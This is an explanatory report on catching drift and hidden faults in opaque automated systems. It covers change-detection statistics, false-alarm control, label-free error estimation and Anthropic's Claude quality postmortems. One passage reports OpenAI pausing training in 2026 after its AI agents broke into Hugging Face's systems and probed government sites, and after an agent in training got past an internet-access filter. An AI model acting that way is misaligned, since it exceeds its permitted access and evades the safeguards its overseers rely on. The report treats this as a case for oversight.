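Any complex system varies for reasons nobody knows. A plant with 300 charts, each with a false alarm every 300 days, will have one false alarm a day on average. A false alarm has no cause to find, so if operators had to explain every alarm before releasing the component, they could never release it after a false one. They have to confirm that the change is real before they require an explanation. In the running example, they could give the component 20,000 fresh tests after an alarm. A healthy component will fail more than 120 of them only about 2% of the time, while one whose failure rate has risen to 0.7% will fail that many about 95% of the time.

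Confirming changes filters out noise, but a confirmed change can still be trivial, such as a rise from 0.50% to 0.52%, and operators may never learn what caused it. They could ignore changes below a certain size, but they would then be accepting a change because it is small, without knowing its cause, which concedes much of the argument to the second view. A defender of the fourth view can limit the exemption to changes that would be too small to matter even if every extra failure were of the worst kind. This would exempt very little in the running example. If the extra failures are the start-up kind that causes an accident once in 100,000 times, a rise of 0.02 percentage points would increase the expected number of accidents by 160%.

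A demand for explanations can also produce bad ones. The staff at Davis-Besse could explain every sign they saw, attributing the leak to the relief valves, the deposits to the flanges and the colour of the deposits to age. A rule that required only an explanation would have let them keep running the reactor. A stricter rule might have made matters worse, because each day of shutdown costs money and the first plausible explanation would end the shutdown.

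The remedy is to check whether the expected consequences of each explanation actually occurred. Three such checks were possible at the time. If the valves had been the whole cause, the leak rate should have returned to its old level after the repair in May 1999, but it stayed three to five times higher. If old flange leaks had caused the deposits, the deposits should have stopped growing when the flanges stopped leaking. The task force also points out that steam from the valves would have carried much less boric acid than the reactor's water, so the valves were a poor explanation for the clogged coolers.

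This kind of test also works on an opaque system, because nobody has to inspect the inside of the network. Suppose engineers blame a software update for the component's four extra failures a day. They can restore the old version on a test machine, give both versions the same cases and compare how often they fail. If the old version fails just as often, the explanation is wrong. If it has two fewer failures a day, the update explains half the increase and the other half is still unexplained. A successful test identifies which change caused the extra failures, but not how it caused them.

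### What would allow a restart

A rule for stopping also needs a condition for starting again. After the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC sent FirstEnergy a letter requiring it to determine the root causes, and the restart needed the agency's approval. The condition was demanding, but engineers knew how to meet it. Investigators could measure the cavity and examine the nozzles, so Bergendahl could report a cause within six weeks.

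Separate incidents, rather than a drifting score, led OpenAI to pause work on its most capable models in 2026. In July, a group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI then suspended some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

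A second pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent in training had got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

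These pauses only weakly support the fourth view, because an agent that breaks into another company's systems has already done harm, and any of the four views could justify a stop. The condition for resuming is more relevant. It concerns safeguards, so OpenAI could meet it without learning why its agents behaved as they did. That may be the only workable kind of condition for a system that nobody can fully explain. But "confident" is not a measurable standard, and OpenAI, which loses money from the pause, decides when it has met it.

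A month of test failures is too few to show that the plant's safeguards are good enough to justify a restart. At the higher rate, the component fails about 420 reference tests in a month. If engineers simulated what would follow from each failure and the safeguards prevented an accident every time, this would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one wrong setting in 140 gets past them. The plant's limit is based on one in 4 million getting past, and confirming that figure by the same method would take about 12 million failures.

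The assurance has to come from the way the plant is built. A mechanical stop keeps a valve from opening too far, whatever made the component choose the wrong setting. Operators could also return to an earlier version of the component if it still performs as it used to on current cases. Without either option, they may have to leave the component off indefinitely and run the plant on the fallback.

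Intervening has risks too. Kupperman and colleagues expect that lower leak limits would lead to more shutdowns, inspections and repairs, and so expose more workers to radiation. A fallback that fails 1.4% of the time would be worse than the component even after the drop, unless its failures were much less dangerous. Operators therefore need evidence that whatever replaces the component is safer, as well as evidence that it is safe to keep the component running.

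## Whether small drift can be told from noise in time

Operators can act on a drop only once they have noticed it, whichever of the four views they hold. They will notice a large drop within days, but a small one can take months or years to notice, because the number of tests needed grows much faster than the drop shrinks.

Suppose the component's failure rate rises from 0.5% to 0.55%, or one extra failure a day. Operators pool n tests, and want a 90% chance of catching the rise and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. On a bell curve, the alarm threshold must then lie 3.09 standard deviations above the old rate, and the new rate 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold. The two rates have to be 4.37 standard deviations apart, which gives

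n = 4.37² × p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the old rate and d is the rise. Halving the rise quadruples the number of tests.

| New failure rate | Tests needed | Time at 2,000 tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 24,000 | 12 days |
| 0.6% | 95,000 | 48 days |
| 0.55% | 380,000 | 190 days |
| 0.51% | 9.5 million | 13 years |

How much a rise to 0.55% matters depends on the kind of failure. If the extra failures are ordinary, the plant can expect an accident once every 1,800 years instead of once every 2,000. If they are all the dangerous start-up kind, it can expect one about every 400 years, which is two and a half times the agreed risk. The plant could run at that level for half a year before anyone could be confident that the failure rate had changed.

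Operators can shorten the wait by accepting more false alarms. A 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each 190-day period amounts to about one false alarm every 500 years, which is stricter than most plants need. Siegmund's approximation gives an average detection time of about 59 days for a cumulative sum tuned to this rise if operators accept one false alarm every 1,000 days, or 39 days if they accept one every 300.

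Better tests can shorten detection time more than a looser threshold can. If the component always gives the same output for the same input, operators can replay a fixed set of cases, and a single changed answer proves that the component has changed. An update that breaks 0.05% of cases would alter about five answers in 10,000, so one replay of 10,000 cases would almost certainly detect it. Replay doesn't help when the plant has changed and the component has not.

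Drift can also be detected with fewer tests if they target the kind of case where failures have increased. Start-ups make up 2.5% of the work and normally fail 4.4% of the time. If all the extra failures are in start-ups, their failure rate has risen to 6.4%, and about 2,000 start-up tests are enough to show the increase. But operators rarely know in advance which group to watch, and watching many groups makes false alarms more likely.

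### How false alarms multiply

If k independent tests each have a chance a of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − a)^k

A plant that watches 200 signals, each with a 0.1% daily chance of a false alarm, has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm every day. A single signal tested daily at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one in 30 days. Both figures assume the tests are independent. If the 200 signals all moved together, the plant's daily chance would be 0.1%.

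The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. It works whether or not the tests are independent, but it is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. The added delay is bearable. If operators allow one false alarm every 300 days across all 200 signals, each signal can have only one every 60,000 days. Under Lorden's formula, the delay is proportional to the logarithm of that interval, so it roughly doubles, from about eight days to 15 for the drop to 0.7%.

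An engineer who looks back over four months of readings and picks the date where the change seems largest has in effect tested every date, a form of multiple testing that is easy to overlook. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), a review, measured the effect on simulated series of 120 readings in which nothing changed. Thresholds that gave false alarms about 5% of the time for one date chosen in advance gave them 30% to 51% of the time when the search covered 73 dates. Thresholds based on the highest value from the whole search brought the rate back to between 4% and 6%.

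### Two promises about false alarms

If every day carries the same risk, a chart that averages one false alarm every 300 days has a 70% chance of at least one in its first year and is practically certain to have one within ten years. People often confuse a long average time between false alarms with a small chance of ever having one.

The average can also hide early false alarms. If a monitor sounds a false alarm on its first day half the time and after 600 days otherwise, its average run length is about 300 days. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) warn about this in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*. Their method guarantees an average run length and also keeps the chance of a false alarm in the first m measurements to at most m divided by that guaranteed average. With one measurement a day and a guaranteed average of 300 days, the chance of a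 false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 10%.

The second promise limits the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life, say to 5%. No monitor with a finite average run length can meet it, because such a monitor is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend the second promise where a false alarm is unacceptable and the first where people can tolerate one occasionally. By that standard, the first promise is enough for an alarm that sends an engineer to look at the test results, but an alarm that automatically shuts down a plant may need the second.

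The second promise makes a monitor slower as it ages. Operators have to spread a fixed 5% over an endless series of days, so each later day gets a smaller share and needs stronger evidence. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, proved in October 2026 that no detector can avoid this, even one that knows exactly how the data will look before and after the change. The unavoidable delay grows like

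delay ≈ ln(t/α)/D

where t is the time that has passed without a change, α is the permitted chance of ever having a false alarm, and D, as before, is the average evidence from one measurement after the change.

For the drop to 0.7%, D is 0.71 a day, so a monitor that has run ten times as long needs only about three more days. For the rise to 0.55%, D is about 0.05 a day, and the same tenfold increase in running time adds about 47 days. The second promise therefore adds little delay for large drops but a long delay for small ones.

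*Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett, July 2026) proposes a compromise that limits the chance of a false alarm in any window of a chosen length, such as 14 days. This is easier to plan around, since a manager can decide how many wasted call-outs the staff can handle in that time.

They find the threshold by simulation. They generate many series in which nothing changes, run the daily test on each, and record the strongest evidence of a change in the window. To allow false alarms in 20% of windows, they choose the threshold that 20% of these series cross. The simulation accounts for the overlap between daily tests, which in their case look back over the same seven days. The next table gives their results for a single measurement and a 14-day window.

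| Threshold | False alarm within 14 days | Catches a shift of one standard deviation within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every day, no correction | 31% | 64% |
| Bonferroni, aiming for 20% | 11% | 45% |
| Simulated, aiming for 20% | 22% | 57% |

Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 51% of the time. These tests overlap, so their combined false alarm rate is already much lower. The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for the overlap, so it sets too strict a threshold and misses real changes.

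The method assumes a stable baseline, and Martin and colleagues leave gradual change for later work. They also applied it to phone-location data from 40 young people and flagged 86 changes in 34 of them. They allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm each week, so some of those changes are probably noise, but there was no independent record to show which.

### Betting on ranks

Most of these calculations assume that operators know what normal data look like. A conformal test martingale assumes much less, because it tests only whether the order of the data still looks random. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), a guide to a software package, distinguishes this test of whether the stream as a whole still behaves as it did from the search for unusual observations.

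It works like the imaginary bets used to test the safety limit, except that the bettor bets on ranks:

1. The monitor gives each new case a score, such as the component's confidence in its output.
2. It ranks the score among all the scores so far. If the 100th score is higher than exactly three others, its rank is (3 + λ)/100, where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every position is equally likely, so the rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
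3. A bettor who started with $1 multiplies the money by a function of the rank that averages 1 over that range, so that the game is fair. One such function is 0.5/√rank. A rank of 0.04 multiplies the money by 2.5, and a rank of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56.
4. The alarm sounds when the money reaches $20, so the chance of ever having a false alarm is again at most 5%.

A drift test can be set up as a series of bets that the system has drifted, with the accumulated winnings measuring the evidence. One low-confidence case adds little to the winnings, but a run of them makes the total large. The test doesn't need a formula for how normal scores are distributed, and it doesn't need labels if the score is computed from the inputs alone.

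Betting can be slow to detect a change that follows a long quiet period. The game is fair on average only because a few lucky bettors win a great deal. A typical bettor who uses the function above on 100 unchanged cases ends up with less than a hundred-millionth of a dollar. When a change comes, the bettor has to win back those losses before the alarm can sound. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period, so a monitor that has run for ten years without a change could need years to detect one.

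The remedy is the same as for the safety-limit test: a new bettor starts with every case, so one of them has no losses to recover. The source of the money determines which promise the monitor keeps:

- If every new bettor gets a fresh dollar, the total stake keeps growing. Some bettor will eventually get lucky, so the monitor can guarantee only a long average run length.
- If all the bettors share a single dollar, the monitor can limit the chance of ever having a false alarm.

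Liu and colleagues split one dollar among the bettors. The first gets 37 cents and has to multiply it by 54 to reach $20. The 1,000th gets about 0.0015 cents and has to multiply it by 1.4 million. Because winnings compound, evidence is measured on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale the 1,000th bettor needs only about three and a half times as much as the first. These shrinking stakes cause the logarithmic delay.

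They compared their restarting method with an earlier one by Shaer and colleagues, in which a single bettor learns how much to bet. When simulated readings shifted by one standard deviation, the earlier method took a median of 24 readings to detect a shift at the start and 216 when 4,000 unchanged readings came first. Across the simulations, the restarting method was two to four times faster after the longest run of unchanged readings. In another test, an image classifier received 8,000 clean photographs and then corrupted ones. The restarting method detected the change after 51 corrupted photographs, and the earlier method after 245.

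Ranking has a second weakness, because new scores join the pool that later scores are ranked against. After a change, each new case is compared with more and more cases like itself and gradually starts to look normal, so a change that operators miss early may become harder to catch. Liu and colleagues, like Shaer and colleagues, avoid this by ranking every new score against a fixed reference sample. That sample only estimates normal behaviour, so they have to ignore any shift in the average rank that errors in the sample could explain. With 1,000 reference cases and 95% confidence, their simplest margin for such errors is 4.3 percentage points.

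This margin is too wide to detect the smallest drifts. A drift that affects one case in 500, such as the rise to 0.7%, can move the average rank by at most 0.2 points. The operators would need about 460,000 reference cases to narrow the margin that far. Conformal monitors work well for noticing that a sensor has degraded or that a plant has started handling unfamiliar cases, but counting failures is a much better way to detect a slight rise in the failure rate.

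### Five detectors on data that never changed

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, July 2026) tested how often common drift detectors raise false alarms. Singh used about 30,000 census records with 14 features, such as age and occupation, and drew a random batch from them on each of 30 simulated days. The underlying data never changed, so every alarm was false. He ran the simulation five times at each of ten batch sizes.

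One of the detectors was the population stability index, which banks use to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit model. It sorts cases into groups and compares the shares:

index = sum over groups of (P − q) × ln(P/q)

where q is a group's share in the reference data and P its share today. According to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, the usual rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as no real change and one of 0.25 or more as a substantial change. Singh set the alarm at 0.2.

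The index is above zero even when nothing has changed, because today's shares always differ a little from the reference by chance. For small differences, ln(P/q) is close to (P − q)/q, so each group contributes about (P − q)²/q. The average of (P − q)² over random samples of n cases is q(1 − q)/n, which makes the average contribution (1 − q)/n. The shares add up to 1, so B groups together give

average index with no change ≈ (B − 1)/n

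This assumes a reference sample much larger than the daily batch. The next table compares the formula's results for Singh's ten groups with the days on which he found false alarms. The last column is for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

| Records a day | Average index with no change | Days with an alarm, of 30: stability index | Days with an alarm, of 30: Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
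|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.036 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With 50 records a day, chance alone brings the index almost to the threshold, but the formula can't account for all of Singh's alarms. At 100 records, the index for one feature should pass 0.2 on about 2% of days. Even if an alarm on any of the 14 features counts, that predicts alarms on about seven days in 30, whereas Singh had them on 29. Rare categories could explain the gap, since the index becomes infinite when a group is empty, but Singh doesn't report how he handled them.

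Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms and made the tests less sensitive, but his tables support neither claim. The false alarm counts are identical with and without the correction for every test and batch size, and the results for real drift include only uncorrected tests. He also gives the corrected threshold for 14 features as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30 for a single feature, so the 0.2 to 0.4 days he reports across 14 features is suspiciously low. Perhaps the software corrected for multiple features in both sets of runs. The result for the stability index at 50 records is believable because it follows from the mathematics, but the other results need independent replication.

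A fixed cut-off can also miss real drift. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) finds that the usual cut-offs lead to replacing the model too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large. If the operators in the running example applied the index to passes and fails, the rise from 0.5% to 0.7% would give a value of 0.0007, about 300 times too small to trigger Singh's alarm. The alarm would not trigger until the failure rate reached nearly 8%.

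Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use these benchmarks without considering their error rates. Operators can instead calculate a threshold from the false-alarm rate they will accept. When nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, the index multiplied by the number of records being checked roughly follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for sums of squared errors. For ten groups and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.56 with 50 records, 0.14 with 200 and 0.014 with 2,000.

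### When the baseline is wrong

The estimate of 190 days to detect a rise to 0.55% also depends on operators knowing the old failure rate exactly. If they have to estimate it from a baseline period as long as the new one, they need 380 days of each. If they have only 190 days of baseline, no amount of new data will give them the same certainty, because the error in the baseline alone is already as large as the test can tolerate.

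A short baseline also makes the false alarm rate unpredictable. If a healthy component's true rate is 10 failures a day, its average measured over 30 days has a standard error of 0.6. If the operators measure 9.4, the three-deviation chart will sound at 19 failures in a day and give a false alarm about every 140 days. If they measure 10.6, it will sound at 21 and give one about every 650 days. One baseline month in three will give an average outside this range.

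Even new methods tend to leave this problem unsolved. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, train a model on normal data and apply a cumulative sum to its prediction errors, so they need no examples of faults. But they assume enough normal data to make the error in the baseline negligible, and leave tests that allow for this error to future work. The assumption is reasonable for network traffic, where normal data are abundant, but less so for a component that its supplier updates every few months.

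Correlated readings cause false alarms too. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* reports a simulation in which each reading had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before and there was no change to detect. The test shuffled individual readings to see what chance could produce. It was meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time, but did so in 488 of 1,000 series. Shuffling destroys the correlation, so the ordinary ups and downs of the unshuffled series looked like changes.

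Shuffling blocks of five consecutive readings gave false alarms 10% of the time and caught a real change 70% of the time. Blocks of 20 reduced false alarms to 4.5%, but the test then caught a real change only 22% of the time. Correlated readings contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If the plant's daily failure counts had a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, halving with each extra day between them, their long-run average would be as uncertain as one from a third as many independent days, so the 190 days would become 570.

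Many operators use a rolling baseline, such as the previous three months, which adjusts to legitimate changes in the plant but also to drift. Suppose the failure rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a month, and each month the operators compare the latest average with that of the previous three months. The difference is about 0.4 failures a day, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 from chance variation. If the alarm limit is three standard deviations, the chance of an alarm in any month is below 1%. The failure rate would reach the 1% safety limit after 50 months, most likely without an alarm. A baseline frozen at the start would reveal the drift within about ten months, when the failure rate was around 0.6%.

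A monitor can miss a sudden change in the same way. Once the rolling baseline and the current window both contain only data from after the change, comparing them no longer reveals it, and a monitor that keeps no older evidence may never detect it.

A frozen baseline goes out of date, so operators have to replace it occasionally, after a new season or an approved update. They can keep the old baselines and compare each new one with the first as well as the previous one. If each baseline covers 90 days, a difference of 1.4 failures a day is three standard deviations, enough to reveal a rise in the failure rate to about 0.57% spread over several replacements.

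## Whether the monitored numbers show what matters

A precise monitor with a sound baseline can still miss a serious fault if the fault barely changes the number that operators watch. The plant's integrity score counts failures on 2,000 daily tests. For the score to show how safely the component runs the plant, the tests must resemble the plant's real work, run on the same equipment and software, and include the situations where a failure could hurt someone.

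Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published accounts of two periods when its products got worse and its own tests mostly failed to show it. Claude is a general-purpose product, not a control system, so most of its mistakes waste users' time without endangering anyone. The accounts are still useful to a plant operator because they give dates and explain why the tests missed the faults.

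### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the equipment and software that run Claude.

| Fault | Began | Models | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Corrected the routing, starting on 4 September |
| A wrong setting occasionally produced text that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Undid the change by 2 September |
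| New code triggered a compiler bug that sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Returned to the old code, starting on 4 September |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

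Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began, and started correcting the routing 30 days after that fault began. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

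Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could make an error partway through a test and still reach the right answer. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look random. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely word sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, which the workaround had been hiding for months. The bug came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

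Engineers never reproduced this bug on Sonnet 4, but they returned that model to the old code as a precaution. The decision is easy to defend because the new code had already caused trouble on another model, which made a fault on Sonnet 4 more likely, and there was little downside to going back to code that had worked before.

### A large fault in a small share of requests

Suppose that requests sent to the wrong servers fail 30 percentage points more often than others. Anthropic gave no such figure, but it serves to show the problem. With 0.8% of requests going to those servers, the overall score falls by

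0.008 × 30 = 0.24 points

If the healthy score is 80%, confirming this drop would take about 530,000 test questions, according to the formula used earlier for small rises in the failure rate. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the drop would be 4.8 points and about 1,300 questions would be enough. An engineer who sent questions only to the suspect servers would need about 40.

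Dilution may explain only part of Anthropic's failure to notice the routing fault. If engineers send their test questions straight to a correctly configured server, the score stays normal however many customers' requests go to the wrong servers. The company has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, to catch such errors.

The same thing can happen at the plant. Suppose two of the 2,000 daily tests simulate an emergency, and the component used to pass nearly all of these but now fails half. Total failures rise from 10 a day to 11. This is the rise to 0.55% that takes about 190 days to confirm, whereas twenty emergency tests would reveal the problem in an afternoon.

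### Three product changes in March and April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a second wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
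- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction telling Claude to keep its text short. This reduced the quality of its programming, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

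Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, and users spent weeks reporting problems before the company had found and fixed all three. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that two months of complaints turned out to reflect real problems. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

The first change was partly a failure of judgement. Internal tests showed slightly lower quality at the medium setting, but the company decided the extra speed was worth it. Users disagreed, so either the tests understated the loss or the company misjudged how much users would mind. A better alarm threshold would not have fixed either problem.

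The deletion bug got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Some staff were therefore testing a different version from the one customers had, and it took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version.

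The tests for the third change covered too little. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for two models.

Early explanations were again unreliable. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that the head of Claude Code had responded to the criticism by pointing to the lower default and to a February feature that lets the model decide how much to reason. Anthropic's later account doesn't list that feature among the causes.

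Complaints worked better than tests in both periods, but the two periods are a biased sample because Anthropic wrote its accounts after the complaints had proved justified. The accounts don't show how often complaints rise when nothing is wrong, or how many faults both users and tests missed. A plant's controller also has few users to complain about it. The closest equivalent is the people who work beside the machinery, whose remarks about odd valve movements operators could log as another series to monitor.

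### A separate score for each group

The usual remedy for dilution is to keep a separate score for each group of cases. Operators can group cases by situation, such as start-ups and emergencies, or by how the system handled them, such as which server or software version it used. A routing fault like Anthropic's would stand out in a comparison of servers but might not show up in a comparison of topics.

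Five operating states, four production lines and three sensor models make 60 groups. The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms across all 60, but each group then needs about 50% more tests. For example, confirming the rise in start-up failures from 4.4% to 6.4% would take about 3,100 start-up tests instead of 2,000.

The shortage of tests is a bigger problem than the false alarms. If the plant spreads its 2,000 daily tests evenly over 60 groups, each group gets 33 a day and takes about three months to reach 3,100. It is better to choose a few groups where failures are dangerous and test those more often than they occur in normal work. About 50 of the daily tests are now start-ups, and raising that to 200 would cut the time to collect 2,000 of them from 40 days to ten. Operators can still calculate the overall failure rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of the plant's real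 work.

Separate scores help only with groups that somebody thought to define. Before the deletion bug appeared, few people would have set up a separate score for sessions idle for more than an hour. Engineers can search past failures for a group that stands out, but such a search will usually find one by chance, so they need to confirm it with new tests of that group.

### Estimating errors without correct answers

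Reference tests leave out whatever their designers didn't foresee. Monitoring the plant's real decisions would fill this gap, but someone has to work out the correct answers (labels). Several methods are designed to estimate the error rate from the inputs alone, or with very few labels.

The simplest method is importance weighting, which recalculates an old error rate for a new mix of cases. In the earlier example, where start-ups rise from 2.5% to 7.5% of the work, it gives the new failure rate of 0.7% without any new labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume the relation between inputs and correct answers is unchanged. If a worn valve changes the correct settings while the inputs look the same, the estimate stays at 0.5% however many failures there are.

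In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) extended Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk-tracking test, which needs labels, to unlabelled data. They train a second model to predict from each input how large the first model's error will be. Because these predictions are often inaccurate, they use only how the predictions rank the cases. They flag cases whose predicted error is above a cut-off, which they choose using labelled data from before deployment. The aim is to catch as many large errors as possible while keeping wrongly flagged cases below 20% of all flagged cases. After deployment, they track the share of cases flagged, subtract the share of cases wrongly flagged in the labelled data, and apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to the result.

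The method limits false alarms if the share of cases wrongly flagged in use is no higher than it was on the labelled data. A plant could break this assumption by switching to a raw material that looks unusual but that the component handles well. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings. However, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so the method can still miss a harmful change. In the case of the worn valve, the assumption holds, but the second model receives the same inputs as before and makes the same predictions, so no alarm sounds.

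Amoukou and colleagues first tested their method on artificial shifts, which they created in four datasets by leaving certain groups out of the training data and then bringing them back. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. They then tested income predictions across American states and years, where the differences were real. The method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, though only 2% of its alarms were false, and the simple average detected 1%. A monitor that misses about half of harmful shifts can usefully supplement a plant's reference tests but can't replace them.

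Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement between models to detect failures. They train the last layer of a network as a range of plausible layers instead of a single one. After deployment, they draw many versions from that range, run them all on the same unlabelled inputs, and record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model. An alarm sounds if this rate is higher than in 90% of samples from normal data. The method depends on plausible models disagreeing more on cases the main model gets wrong.

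The results varied widely. With images of lymph nodes from a different hospital, the method detected the drop in performance 89% of the time from ten images and 99% of the time from 50. With heart disease records, it did so 38% of the time from ten patients, 25% from 20 and 69% from 50. The 69% figure has a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across repeated runs, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this noise as a shortcoming. On a large set of hospital records, the method raised few alarms over several years in which the model's accuracy held steady. It also detected the drop when researchers gave a model trained on younger adults a growing share of older patients.

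A few true labels remove the need for such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* has a second model guess the missing labels, then uses the true ones to correct its guesses:

estimated error = average guessed error on unlabelled cases + average of (true error − guessed error) on labelled cases

Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 4% on decisions that engineers have not checked. On the decisions they have checked, the guesses imply 3%, but the true rate is 5%. The correction adds this two-point difference, making the estimate 6%. Even if the guesses are poor, the estimate is right on average, provided that the checked decisions are a random sample of current work.

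The combined method was only modestly faster than using true labels alone. In one experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, one labelled and 15 unlabelled at each step. Its error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A method using no labels never raised an alarm during the experiment. The settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is far too high for an automatic shutdown.

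The guesses save more labels when guessed errors correlate more closely with true ones. If the correlation is r and unlabelled cases are plentiful, the variance formula implies that operators can cut the number of labels by at most a fraction r² and keep the same precision. A checking program that catches half of the plant's failures, and is wrong in half of its reports, has an r of about 0.5, so it would save at most about a quarter of the engineers' work.

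### Output probabilities on fixed prompts

Operators can also look for changes in the component without checking whether its answers are right. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and those probabilities can shift before its answer changes.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to a model and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, partly because the server processes other people's requests in the same batch. The researchers therefore averaged the log probabilities over several replies and tested whether the averages had changed by more than chance would explain. This test detected a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one small adjustment of the model's weights based on one example.

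Across many small changes to five models, the method ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a test with 100 algebra questions. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the method's main advantage is its lower cost. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year with the letter "x" and $332 with the algebra questions.

They then monitored 189 commercial services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of four providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method cannot distinguish an update from a hardware change, or show whether the answers got worse. One of the changes was probably a superficial change in how the service split text into tokens. The analysis also compared each day with the one before and required a very large jump, so it would probably have missed slow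 drift, as a rolling baseline can.

Many services don't reveal their probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes without them by using prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even with randomness turned down to its minimum, the model gives each token about half the time. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same one. If an unchanged model is given one of these prompts three times, it has a one in four chance of giving the same token each time. The chance of this happening on all of five independent prompts is about one in 1,000. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in eight of 53 services. The provider's public log confirmed one of these, the replacement of a model with an entirely different one.

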